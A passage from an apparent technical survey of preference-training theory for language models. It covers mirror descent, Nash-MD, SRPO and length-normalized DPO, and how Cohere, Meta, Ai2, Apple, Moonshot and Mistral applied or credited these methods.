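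### One step of mirror descent

IPO measures each response against a fixed opponent, so its policy need not be an equilibrium. To find an equilibrium, a learner has to keep adjusting to an opponent that improves as well. Mirror descent makes such adjustments in small steps:

1. Take the current policy π_t and give each response a score s(y). The score may be a reward or a win rate.
2. Among all policies, find the one that maximizes η · (average score) − KL(π ‖ π_t), where η is the step size.
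3. The solution is π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp( η · s(y) ) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.
4. Make this the current policy, recompute the scores and repeat.

The formula in step 3 is the closed-form solution for RLHF with the latest policy as the reference and 1/η as the KL coefficient. The three-response example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 shows the effect at η = 0.5:

| Policy | A | B | C |
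|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After 1 step | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| After 2 steps | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| After 4 steps | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

Two steps give the RLHF solution for β = 1, and four steps give the solution for β = 0.5. With more steps, the policy approaches one that always answers C, as it does in repeated DPO with an updated reference policy.

To keep the policy near the original reference, a learner can blend the two before each step:

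m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π₀(y)^(ηβ).

It then applies step 3 to m_t instead of π_t. With fixed rewards, this converges to the penalized optimum for β, and each step multiplies the remaining error in the log-odds by 1 − ηβ.

### Convergence of the last policy

The scores in a game change along with the policy. In the cyclic example, suppose the current policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Against this policy, A wins 53% of the time, B 42% and C 55%. As C becomes more common, B's win rate rises, and once B is more common, A's win rate rises too. Ordinary mirror descent can circle the equilibrium indefinitely. The average of all its policies does converge, but using that average for a language model would mean storing many copies of the model and sampling from all of them.

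Munos and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called Nash-MD. It includes the KL penalty in the game by subtracting β · KL(π ‖ π₀) from one player's payoff and adding β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀) for the other. The penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. The update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ m_t) ),

so the opponent is the blend m_t. Standard mirror descent on the penalized game differs only in using π_t as the opponent. Shani and colleagues proved convergence for that version in 2024, as Munos and colleagues note in a revision of their paper, but at a speed that depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response. For a language model this probability is extremely small.

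Their theorem has no such dependence. After each step,

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η_t β) · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) + 2η_t².

The first term on the right shrinks the distance to the equilibrium, and the second is the error added by the finite step size. With step sizes η_t = 2/(β(t+2)), the distance after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). This bound falls to 0.1 after 80 steps at β = 1, about 8,000 at β = 0.1 and about 200,000 at β = 0.02. The reference policy is never more than 1/(8β²) from the equilibrium, so for any β the bound provides no information until about 64 steps.

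A step here is an exact update of every response's probability with a known preference function. The theorem measures optimization and doesn't say how many human comparisons are needed to learn P. (The regret bounds for general preferences, covered with greedy sampling, do address that question.)

For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy-gradient step. The policy generates one response, an approximate blend of the policy and the reference generates another, and a preference model provides the training signal. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version, which gave the reference policy a weight of 0.125 in the blend, beat an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. Policies trained against the current policy alone beat the baseline 49% of the time, and those trained against the fixed starting model did so only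 15% of the time, possibly because the trained policies beat the starting model more than 94% of the time and comparisons with it were no longer informative. The RLHF baseline used a different learned model for its training signal, and Munos and colleagues say the experiments do not aim to show that one method is superior.

IPO can also approximate an equilibrium if both responses in each new pair come from the current policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) treats this online version as equivalent to Nash-MD. Munos and colleagues claim only that it corresponds to self-play, the special case of Nash-MD in which the reference policy has no weight in the blend.

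### From a min–max problem to a supervised loss

Solving a game by repeated play requires fresh responses at every step. Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, set up a different game whose solution can be fitted to existing comparisons. In self-improving robust preference optimization (SRPO), a writer π produces a response y, and an improver π† reads y and produces a revision y′. The problem is

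min over π, max over π† of: average of P(y′ ≻ y) − β · KL(π† ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The improver is trained to write revisions that people prefer to the original, and the writer is trained to leave as little room for improvement as possible. Both are penalized for moving away from the reference policy.

For a fixed y, the improver's problem is ordinary KL-penalized optimization with P(y′ ≻ y) as the reward. Its solution is

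π†(y′|y) = π₀(y′|y) · exp( P(y′ ≻ y)/β ) / Z(y),

and the value it achieves is β log Z(y). The writer therefore minimizes the average of β log Z(y) plus its own penalty, which gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) / Z(y).

A response becomes less likely the more a revision could improve it.

The remaining steps remove Z. Let h(y) = β log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) be the writer's implicit reward and h†(y′|y) the same quantity for the improver. The two solutions together imply that P(y′ ≻ y) = h†(y′|y) − h(y) − c, where c is the same for all responses. Exchanging y and y′ gives a second equation, and subtracting it from the first removes c. Because P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y), the result is

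2P(y′ ≻ y) − 1 = h†(y′|y) − h†(y|y′) + h(y′) − h(y).

(In the paper's version of this identity the last two terms have the wrong signs, but they are right in the loss used for training.) If labelers preferred y₁ to y₂, the observed value of the left-hand side is 1, and the loss on that comparison is

( h†(y₁|y₂) − h†(y₂|y₁) + h(y₁) − h(y₂) − 1 )².

Training doesn't require a reward model, new responses or the Bradley–Terry assumption. One network can fill both roles, because the improver is the same model with an earlier response added to its prompt.

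This loss alone doesn't determine the solution. With three responses, the identity gives three equations, one for each pair, but the writer and improver have eight free probabilities between them. Choi and colleagues derive a second loss that trains only the improver. It compares the probability of switching to the other response with the probability of repeating the given one. Together, the two losses determine both policies if the data cover every pair.

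Choi and colleagues use a small example with three responses, A, B and C, to show why they call the method robust. A beats B 99% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time and B 75% of the time, so C is the best response. The table gives the exact solutions at β = 1 with a uniform reference policy. In the skewed data, 70% of the responses are B.

| Response | IPO, even data | IPO, skewed data | SRPO, either data set |
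|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

When B is overrepresented, IPO's top choice switches from C to A because A beats B almost every time. When Choi and colleagues trained policies on 10,000 sampled pairs, DPO also switched from C to A, while SRPO kept C on top. They used only the joint loss in this test, so the result also depended on which of its many minimizers the training reached.

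The main SRPO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. On news articles, which were absent from the training data, SRPO's summaries beat human-written ones 90% of the time after five revisions, about 15 points more than DPO's. The methods' results were closer on Reddit posts. On the harder Arena-Hard prompts, SRPO led DPO and IPO by 4 points without revision and by 6 points after one revision. Five revisions require generating six responses per prompt, so part of the largest gain comes from extra computation. But revising didn't help the DPO and IPO models, which suggests that SRPO's improver had learned something those models had not.

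### Cohere's choice for Command A

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes the training of an open-weight, 111-billion-parameter model for business use. After supervised fine-tuning, Cohere tried four methods of preference training for following instructions: DPO, IPO, SRPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), an earlier method that ranks a preferred response above a rejected one. Cohere found that SRPO performed best across its evaluation tasks and chose an SRPO-trained checkpoint as its instruction model. It then trained six specialized models from this checkpoint and merged their parameters.

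The account of this comparison gives no scores for the four methods, so readers can't tell by how much SRPO won or whether Cohere tuned the alternatives equally well. All five SRPO authors worked at Cohere. Two of them, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and Matthieu Geist, had earlier worked on Nash-MD at DeepMind, and Azar was also the first author of the IPO paper. Having SRPO's inventors on staff probably made Cohere more likely to try the method and better able to make it work.

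For its safety model, Cohere used IPO instead of its own method and gave the preference loss and a supervised loss equal weight. It found that IPO and DPO performed similarly and that SLiC gave a worse balance between refusing too much and too little. The similar performance of IPO and DPO is weak evidence for the analysis by Azar and colleagues, who predicted that DPO would overfit.

In the final stage, which Cohere calls polishing, SRPO alternated with online reinforcement learning. Cohere says it used SRPO again because the method is robust and can refine responses. For general preferences, a Bradley–Terry reward model scored the responses, and Cohere used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the preferred and rejected responses. Ranking responses by a single score can't produce cyclic preferences, so these pairs did not use SRPO's ability to work without the Bradley–Terry assumption.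 Cohere also averaged log-probabilities over the length of each response to control for length, which the derivation above does not do.

Even so, Command A is a clear case of theory published since 2023 affecting a released model. Cohere used the whole SRPO method in training, including its distinctive part, the improver. SRPO's theory derives a loss and identifies its minimizer, but gives no bound on the number of comparisons. For the online stage, Cohere similarly used contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), a 2024 method, and mentions its "strong theoretical guarantees", in particular that it recovers the KL-penalized optimum even from existing data. Without these papers, Cohere would probably have used DPO or IPO for the instruction model, since it had both running.

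### Mirror descent at Apple and Moonshot

Apple's 2024 report on its foundation models describes an RLHF algorithm called mirror descent with leave-one-out estimation (MDLOO). For the mirror descent part, the algorithm penalizes KL divergence from the latest policy instead of using PPO's clipping. For the leave-one-out part, it scores each response by subtracting the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from the response's own reward, so it doesn't need a separate network to predict the expected reward.

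A year later, Apple wrote that it "continued to use" REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) as its main RLHF algorithm for its on-device and server models. RLOO uses the same leave-one-out average. In its 2025 description of RLHF, Apple credits the 2024 paper that applied RLOO to language models and doesn't mention mirror descent. Apple therefore kept the leave-one-out average, but it is unclear whether it kept mirror descent.

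Moonshot AI's report on Kimi k1.5, from January 2025, describes its reinforcement learning as a variant of online mirror descent. The company kept the same loss for Kimi K2 in July 2025. Much of this training used problems with checkable answers, so it is only partly RLHF. The loss comes from solving step 3 above for the score:

s(y) = (1/η) · log( π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y) ) + (1/η) · log Z.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, so Moonshot replaces the last term with the average reward s̄ of several sampled responses. Training then minimizes the average of

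( s(y) − s̄ − (1/η) · log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) )².

This substitution changes the result. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and η = 1, the exact step gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, while the loss with the average reward gives 0.33, 0.39 and 0.28. The average reward is never higher than the term it replaces, so the targets would make the probabilities add up to more than one. The best fit has to fall short, and it does so most for responses whose probability rises most. If z is the ratio of new to old probability, the solution satisfies

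s(y) − s̄ = (1/η) · log z + k · z,

where k is a positive constant that depends on the rewards and η. This has the same form as the link function in χPO, which its inventors designed to combine a KL and a χ² penalty. Moonshot's approximation therefore adds a caution about rare responses that ordinary mirror descent lacks. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) is a theoretical study of this effect, published a year after Kimi k1.5.

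Cohere's CoPG avoids the approximation with a loss that compares the sampled responses in pairs, which amounts to subtracting the average log-ratio as well as the average reward. Z then cancels, as it does in DPO, so the loss still targets the exact optimum.

Apple's and Moonshot's algorithms draw on older theory. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (a 2022 conference paper, according to Lambert's bibliography) adapted the mirror descent update to neural-network policies, and it concerns reinforcement learning in general rather than learning from comparisons. Both companies could have built the same algorithms without any of the results proved about RLHF since 2023.

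## What reports on released models use and credit

Cohere took SRPO from a theoretical paper and credited the paper. Most other developers who describe their preference training use DPO or a policy-gradient method, and they usually cite cost and benchmark scores as their reasons.

The table below covers six developers whose accounts identify the update rule. Apple, Cohere and Moonshot appeared in the previous section. The other three accounts are Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Mistral AI's *Ministral 3* (2026) and *Tulu 3* (2024) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that releases its data and code along with its models. The sample favours developers who publish their models' weights, because they tend to publish more about their methods too. The newest entry dates from January 2026, so the table leaves out the flagship models released since then.

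A dash means the table has no information on a point. "None described" is only weak evidence that a developer didn't use a technique, since developers can use one without mentioning it.

| Model | Update rule | Source of comparisons or scores | Exploration bonus | Pessimism term | Theory credited | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | DPO with β = 0.1 and a likelihood term | Six rounds of new human comparisons | None described | Likelihood term, added for stability | DPO paper | Less compute than PPO, better scores |
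| Tülu 3 (2024) | Length-normalized DPO | One data set, rated by GPT-4o | None described | None described | DPO paper | Simpler and faster than PPO, best score among DPO variants |
| Apple's models (2024, 2025) | MDLOO, later RLOO | Reward model, on newly generated responses | – | – | Mirror descent in 2024, RLOO paper in 2025 | – |
| Kimi k1.5 and K2 (2025) | Squared loss from mirror descent | Largely automatic checks, on newly generated responses | – | None intended, but the loss has a similar effect | Mirror descent | – |
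| Command A (2025) | SRPO, then SRPO alternating with CoPG | Comparisons, then reward-model scores | – | – | SRPO and CoPG papers | Best of four methods tested, robustness |
| Ministral 3 (2026) | Online DPO after reinforcement learning | Reward model, on newly generated responses | – | – | – | Better conversation and instruction following |

Meta and Ai2 credit the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, which derives the DPO loss but gives no bound on the number of comparisons. Cohere is the clearest example of a developer that mentions guarantees as an advantage of a method.

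The table has no rows for GPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's public documents on their current models focus on capabilities and safety tests, and describe training in general terms such as human feedback and reinforcement learning. They don't give the loss, the KL coefficient or the schedule for collecting comparisons, so readers can't tell whether the companies use optimism bonuses or confidence sets. OpenAI and Anthropic last described preference training in detail in 2022.

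### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta repeated the same cycle six times for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters:

1. Annotators hold conversations in which they compare two responses, from two different models, at each turn. They rate how much better the preferred response is on a four-level scale, and sometimes edit it to make a third, still better response.
2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
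3. The latest model, usually the best one from the previous round, generates between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks the best.
4. Meta fine-tunes the pre-trained model on these responses and on other examples, many of them synthetic.
5. DPO trains the resulting model, mainly on the most recent comparisons.

Meta also averaged the parameters of models from several runs at each stage. As the models improved, it gave annotators more complex prompts in the areas where the models lagged.

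Meta explains that recent comparisons more closely match the responses of the model being trained, which is an informal version of the coverage argument. But Meta credits the rounds to its own work on Llama 2, which came out before Xiong and colleagues analysed this kind of loop.

The cycle also differs from the theorems' algorithms, which refit to every comparison collected so far. Meta did this for the reward model but not for DPO. That would make sense if old comparisons still show what people like but are less useful for training a policy that no longer gives such responses. Tang and colleagues' results on offline training are consistent with this explanation.

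Meta compares responses from two different models, which resembles the substitutes that Xiong and colleagues list for their enhancer. Meta says it does this because the models have different strengths and the data become more varied, and it doesn't describe any measure of uncertainty.

The reference policy also changes, because DPO starts from a new supervised model each round. This weakens the KL penalty, as it does in Tran and colleagues' rounds. Picking the best of 30 responses can by itself produce a KL divergence of up to log 30 − 29/30, or about 2.4, from the model that generated them, and Meta doesn't describe a penalty on the total distance from the first model.

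Meta also discarded pairs whose responses annotators rated as close in quality. This removes noisy labels but biases a Bradley–Terry fit. Suppose a labeler perceives the true difference in reward plus logistic noise and prefers whichever response seems better, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. If the true difference is 1, the better response wins 73% of all comparisons. It wins 81% of those where the perceived difference is at least 1 in either direction, so fitting only those pairs gives a difference of 1.43. Scaling up the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as lowering β, so in this example training with β = 0.1 would act like training with β = 0.07.

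Some of Meta's changes address problems that don't arise in the theorems. The special tokens that mark where a message begins and ends appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the DPO loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta found that this could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly, so it left those tokens out of the loss. Because most theorems treat a response as a single choice, they can't represent conflicting pressure on individual tokens.

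Meta moved closer to the standard theory in the loss it used to train its reward models. The loss for Llama 2 included a margin that required a larger difference in score when annotators strongly preferred one response. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew, leaving the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

### How developers compared losses

Meta also tried PPO. It reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows precise instructions. It gives no scores for the comparison.

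Meta's result doesn't contradict the experiments in which training on new responses did better than offline DPO, because Meta's DPO wasn't fully offline. It used human comparisons of responses from recent models, while PPO would have generated its own responses during training and relied on a reward model to judge them. The result suggests that frequent new human comparisons can make up for the lack of sampling during training, but it doesn't show that DPO on a fixed data set is as good as PPO.

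Ai2's account of Tülu 3 is more detailed. Ai2 started from Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.1 models and collected no new human comparisons for the preference stage. For each prompt, four models drawn from a pool each wrote a response, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 used the response with the highest average rating as the preferred one and a randomly chosen lower-rated response as the rejected one. The final data sets had about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

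Ai2 used DPO while developing its data because it was simpler and faster than PPO. It then compared standard DPO with length-normalized DPO and with SimPO, a variant without a reference policy. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the supervised model.

The length-normalized loss divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, written |y|. The implicit reward becomes

h(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ).

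If a 100-token response and a 400-token response both have a log-ratio of 20, standard DPO with β = 0.1 gives each an implicit reward of 2. The length-normalized version with β = 10 gives the short response 2 and the long one 0.5, so the long response needs a log-ratio of 80 to reach the same reward. Ai2 made the change because it should reduce the bias toward long responses, which is common in human and model preferences.

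The change also alters what DPO optimizes. With unlimited data that cover every response, the fitted policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( |y| · (r(x, y) − c(x)) / β ),

where c(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A response of 400 tokens therefore has an effective KL coefficient of β/400, and one of 100 tokens has β/100. This isn't the closed-form solution from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, so guarantees for that solution don't carry over directly. Ai2 chose the loss because it scored well. (Rafailov and colleagues had proposed length normalization themselves, according to Ai2, but it took later work on SimPO to find settings that made it effective.)

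The experiments on data are easier to connect to theory. In one, Ai2 expanded a set of 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by forming more pairs from the same four responses to each prompt. Average performance stayed about the same, and scores on three benchmarks fell slightly. Adding pairs with new prompts improved average performance. Zhu and colleagues' bounds for rankings lead to a similar expectation, because they depend on the number of independent rankings rather than the number of pairs.

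Ai2 also found that DPO worked better when some pairs included a response from the supervised model it started from. This agrees with the work on coverage, although Ai2 credits earlier experimental work for the data pipeline. The choice of judge mattered little. Models trained on preferences from five judges, including two versions of Llama 3.1, had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3, and Ai2 chose GPT-4o partly because it was cheap and easy to run.

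Variation between training runs limits what such comparisons can show. When Ai2 changed only the random seed of supervised fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model's average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. The smaller model varied much less, from 59.8 to 60.1, and Ai2 ran most of its preference data experiments at that size. A developer with only enough compute to train a large model once per loss could easily mistake noise for an improvement.

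Cost can also outweigh a difference in quality. In the March 2026 talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance while being far cheaper and simpler. He used it for Zephyr, Tülu 2 and 3, and Olmo 2 and 3. The estimate is his own judgment, but it explains why a proof that DPO can fail under poor coverage might not persuade a developer to switch. The developer would need to know how often the failure happens and how much it costs to avoid.

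### Trainers in open-source libraries

Developers can also encounter theoretical methods through software. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for post-training, implements more than 75 methods. Version 0.11.0, released on 19 September 2024 (von Werra, 2026, *trl 1.0.0*), added trainers for XPO and Nash-MD, less than a year after Munos and colleagues published Nash-MD. The library already had a trainer for online DPO.

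Hugging Face's *Releases* records that version 0.26.0, released in December 2025, moved all three to an experimental part of the library. The same version also moved PPO and several offline preference methods there, so Hugging Face was not singling out methods with guarantees.

According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), a method can become stable if enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it, or if it becomes easy enough to maintain. The stable trainers in March 2026 were those for supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), along with their close variants. Hugging Face named several candidates to join them, but not XPO, Nash-MD or online DPO. A later version still offers XPO, but its documentation, Hugging Face's *XPO Trainer*, warns that the interface may change without notice.

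Default settings can nearly remove the distinctive part of a theoretical method. TRL gives XPO's bonus a default weight α of 0.00001. With β = 0.1, the DPO part of the loss initially pushes on each response's log-probability with a weight of 0.05, 5,000 times as large. The bonus always pushes in the same direction, while the pushes from different comparisons partly cancel, so its effect may add up over a long run. Still, a user who keeps the default trains with something close to ordinary online DPO.

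A trainer in a library is weaker evidence of influence than a released model that used the method. Adding XPO took relatively little work because its trainer extends the one for online DPO. Researchers may use a trainer only as a baseline, and large companies often have their own training code. Hugging Face notes that most deployments of TRL are private, which makes its use hard to measure. For the same reason, a trainer's experimental status doesn't prove that nobody uses the method.

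Outside its discussion of TRL's methods, Hugging Face's comparison of nine libraries lists XPO under only one, a research library called OAT. OAT had 218 downloads a month from the main Python package index, compared with 3 million for TRL. These counts include automated downloads and exclude other ways of installing the code, but a gap this large suggests that few developers get XPO from OAT. Another library, veRL, has been used at a scale of 671 billion parameters and offers supervised training and reinforcement learning, but no offline preference methods such as DPO.

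OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and set the KL coefficient themselves. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used this service with coefficients from 0.05 to 2. The service shows that OpenAI maintains a working version of DPO, but not whether OpenAI used DPO to train GPT-4.1 mini.

### Rewards from automatic checks

While theorists were analysing DPO and online RLHF, developers moved much of their effort to mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the answer. This approach is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name Lambert credits to Tülu 3.

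Lambert divides the period since ChatGPT into rough phases. Open-model developers concentrated on supervised fine-tuning in 2023 and DPO in 2024. In 2025 they turned to verifiable rewards and longer recipes, as in Tülu 3, Olmo 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and DeepSeek's R1, and in 2026 to training models that act over many steps. He says human preferences are still used but are "evolving far more slowly" and get less attention from the industry.

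DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO. For each problem, the policy generates a group of solutions, and a checker scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and divides by the standard deviation. If correct solutions score 1, incorrect ones score 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. GRPO is so similar to RLOO that large parts of Hugging Face's code for the two are nearly identical line for line.

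Reinforcement-learning runs can use a lot of compute. Ai2's main run for Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors. According to Lambert, performance was still improving when Ai2 had to stop.

The shift removes several assumptions behind the preference theorems. A checker scores each solution directly, so there is no Bradley–Terry model to fit and no reward function to estimate from noisy choices. It no longer matters how many comparisons are needed to learn the reward, which is the subject of most sample-complexity bounds. Developers have also often dropped the KL penalty. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a KL coefficient of zero for reproducing GSPO, a variant of GRPO from Alibaba's Qwen team.

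Exploration is still a problem. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and generates 16 solutions each time the problem comes up. The chance that at least one is correct is only 1.6%. Otherwise all 16 get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Xie and colleagues identified the same difficulty for online DPO, but here it wastes compute instead of human labels. An optimism bonus could in principle help, although XPO's proof doesn't apply directly because it assumes comparisons and a KL penalty.

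Lambert says the main challenge is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in classical reinforcement learning, over-optimization in RLHF, and generalization to other tasks in RLVR. This is one practitioner's view from an introductory talk, but it may help explain why the developers in the table put so little emphasis on exploration bonuses.

### What remains for preference training

Programs cannot check many of the qualities that users care about, such as whether an explanation is clear, a refusal is reasonable or a joke is funny. Developers therefore still use preferences to train models for general conversation, often after training on problems whose answers a program can check.

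Mistral AI trains the reasoning versions of Ministral 3 with reinforcement learning, then applies online DPO to improve conversation and instruction following. During online DPO, Mistral removes the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, then scores the rest with a reward model.

The closed-form solution predicts what this should do. Write t for the reasoning and a for the answer. If the reward depends only on the answer and the KL penalty covers the whole output, the best policy is

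π⋆(t, a) = π₀(t, a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z.

The best policy multiplies the probability of every line of reasoning behind a given answer by the same factor, so π⋆(t|a) = π₀(t|a). It changes how often the model gives each answer but not the distribution of the reasoning behind that answer. The formula describes only the target that training approaches with enough data. In practice, DPO raises the probability of all the tokens in a preferred response, including the reasoning that happened to precede the answer, so with few comparisons the model could learn accidental features of that reasoning.

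Lambert notes that much of the feedback in RLHF now comes from AI, and both Ai2 and Mistral used models to judge responses in the preference stages described here. Once a developer can get a judgment for the cost of running a model, bounds on the number of labels matter less than how well the judge agrees with people, because more labels from the same judge can't correct its errors.

A model judge may also violate the assumption that choices are random. If it always picks the same response from a pair, the results are one-sided, and Azar and colleagues designed IPO for such data. Ai2 labeled its pairs by comparing average ratings from GPT-4o. Averaging removes much of the randomness, but Ai2 still used a version of the DPO loss.

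Zhao and colleagues argue in their survey of post-training that progress increasingly depends on how developers combine stages rather than on any one objective. The theorems are harder to apply to a sequence of stages, because most of the guarantees concern a single stage that starts from a given reference policy. If that policy comes from reinforcement learning with little or no KL penalty, it may concentrate on a few kinds of response. The preference stage then has less variety to choose from, which weakens a bound that depends on how well the reference policy covers good responses. Theorists could analyse both stages together, but they would need to know how the first stage changes coverage, which the bounds for preference training take as given.

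## Competing assessments of what the theory contributes

Researchers disagree about what RLHF theory is good for, but most give their view only in passing, in an abstract, a related-work section or a talk. Some say that theory mainly justifies methods engineers had already chosen by experiment. Others expect it to produce new methods, usually after a delay and often in the form of a loss function. One could also value theory mostly for explaining failures and identifying limits, whether or not it changes how anyone trains models.

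### Justifying what already worked

Several theorists describe their results as justification for existing RLHF practice. Zhu and colleagues described theirs as validating InstructGPT's success. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tries to explain why a fairly complex two-stage procedure gives the strongest results. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the trained policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n if rewards are linear and the data cover the relevant features. It presents this as "new theoretical evidence for the empirically observed success of RLHF".

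Practitioners also give most of the credit to experiment. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert recalls that DPO appeared in May 2023 but that it took people until about autumn to find data and settings that made it work. He also calls DPO one of several "interchangeable optimizers" in a loop of feedback and training.

*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes how a research result reached Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in December 2025. The result is that DPO can improve a model using pairs of responses that are both worse than the model's own, provided one is clearly better than the other. A Tülu 3 model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76.0% to 81.5% after DPO on responses from two models that scored 75.7% and 44.4%. Supervised training on the better model's responses alone instead lowered the Tülu 3 model's score to 70.3%.

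Applying this research to Olmo 3 raised problems it had not covered. The model sometimes gave its name as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. One supervised model scored lower than another but did much better after both went through DPO. Larger runs also failed because of network and memory settings. Sample-complexity theorems don't address any of these problems. Most of the theorems take the reference policy as given, so they offer little help in choosing between two supervised models.

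Much of the theory is incomplete even as a justification for methods already in use. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier analyses mostly studied specialized algorithms that differ from the standard pipeline. A guarantee for a learner with confidence sets doesn't explain why PPO worked without them. The greedy-sampling theorem of Wu and colleagues covers a method closer to what developers run, but at common KL coefficients it requires far more comparisons than anyone has collected.

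### New methods as loss functions

DPO is the best evidence that theory can do more. According to Lambert, when DPO appeared, many groups were struggling to reproduce the RLHF pipeline with open models, and most models called aligned had received only supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged a known formula into a loss that those groups could run. Cohere's use of SRPO a year after its publication is a more recent example.

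Losses are also easy to adopt. Once a program has the log-probabilities of both responses, the DPO loss takes four lines of code, and a developer can test it on benchmarks without accepting the assumptions behind it. A confidence set over neural networks has no such short implementation. But if developers use benchmarks to decide which loss to keep, the derivation has only given them a candidate to test.

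Some theorists argue that practice should change. Akshay Krishnamurthy and Audrey Huang, who both worked on χPO, wrote in a March 2025 post that existing RLHF methods overfit despite their KL penalty, so they are probably "not adequately regularized" (quoted in the reading list *What I Read*, 2025). They treat this known failure as a reason to look for a better penalty.

The strength of this assessment depends on what counts as theory. DPO and SRPO each came with a derivation but no bound on the number of comparisons needed. They support the claim that mathematics can lead to new methods, but they do not show that a sample-complexity result has done so.

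### What comparisons can't reveal

If a theorem shows that more data can't fix a problem, a developer can stop paying for labels and look for another kind of feedback. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related limit for rewards that depend only on the final outcome. In the worst case, any post-training method may need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the base model.

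*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers tasks such as writing research reports and planning trips, where no program can check the result. It proves that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can be insufficient.

Their model of a language model is a set of circuits, each of which is one way of answering, such as going straight to a solution or stopping to check and backtrack. Post-training can't add circuits and only changes which circuit handles which query. A model of limited size also can't distinguish every query from every other. In one version of their example, the model has to use the same circuit for three queries:

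| | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda score | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The Borda score, from voting theory, gives a circuit two points for each query on which it ranks first and one for each on which it ranks second. Earlier work showed that standard RLHF chooses by this score, so it picks A, although C has the highest total utility. C never ranks first, like a compromise candidate in an election. Labelers agree completely here and the conflict is between queries, unlike in the cyclic example of Munos and colleagues, where the problem came from labelers who wanted different things.

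The main theorem covers every pretrained model and every method that learns only from comparisons. If the model has m circuits and there are far more possible queries than circuits or internal representations, then for some utility function the trained model is worse than the best available one by a factor of at least order √m.

The proof uses a construction from voting theory. In a simplified version, there are 100 circuits and ten equally common groups of queries that the model can't tell apart, each with a different circuit ranked first. Whatever the method does, it uses at least one of those ten circuits for no more than 10% of queries. If that circuit is worth 1 to its own group, where all the others are worth almost nothing, and every circuit is worth about 0.01 to the other nine groups, then using that circuit for every query would give an average utility of 0.11, but the method gets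 at most 0.02. The rankings are the same whichever group has the large difference, so comparisons can't identify that group.

The result depends on whether comparisons show how much better one response is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model they do, because labelers are less consistent when two responses are close in quality. If labelers followed this model in the three-query example, they would prefer C to A 55% of the time and C to B 63% of the time, and the fitted reward would rank C first. The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues therefore don't conflict with the impossibility theorem.

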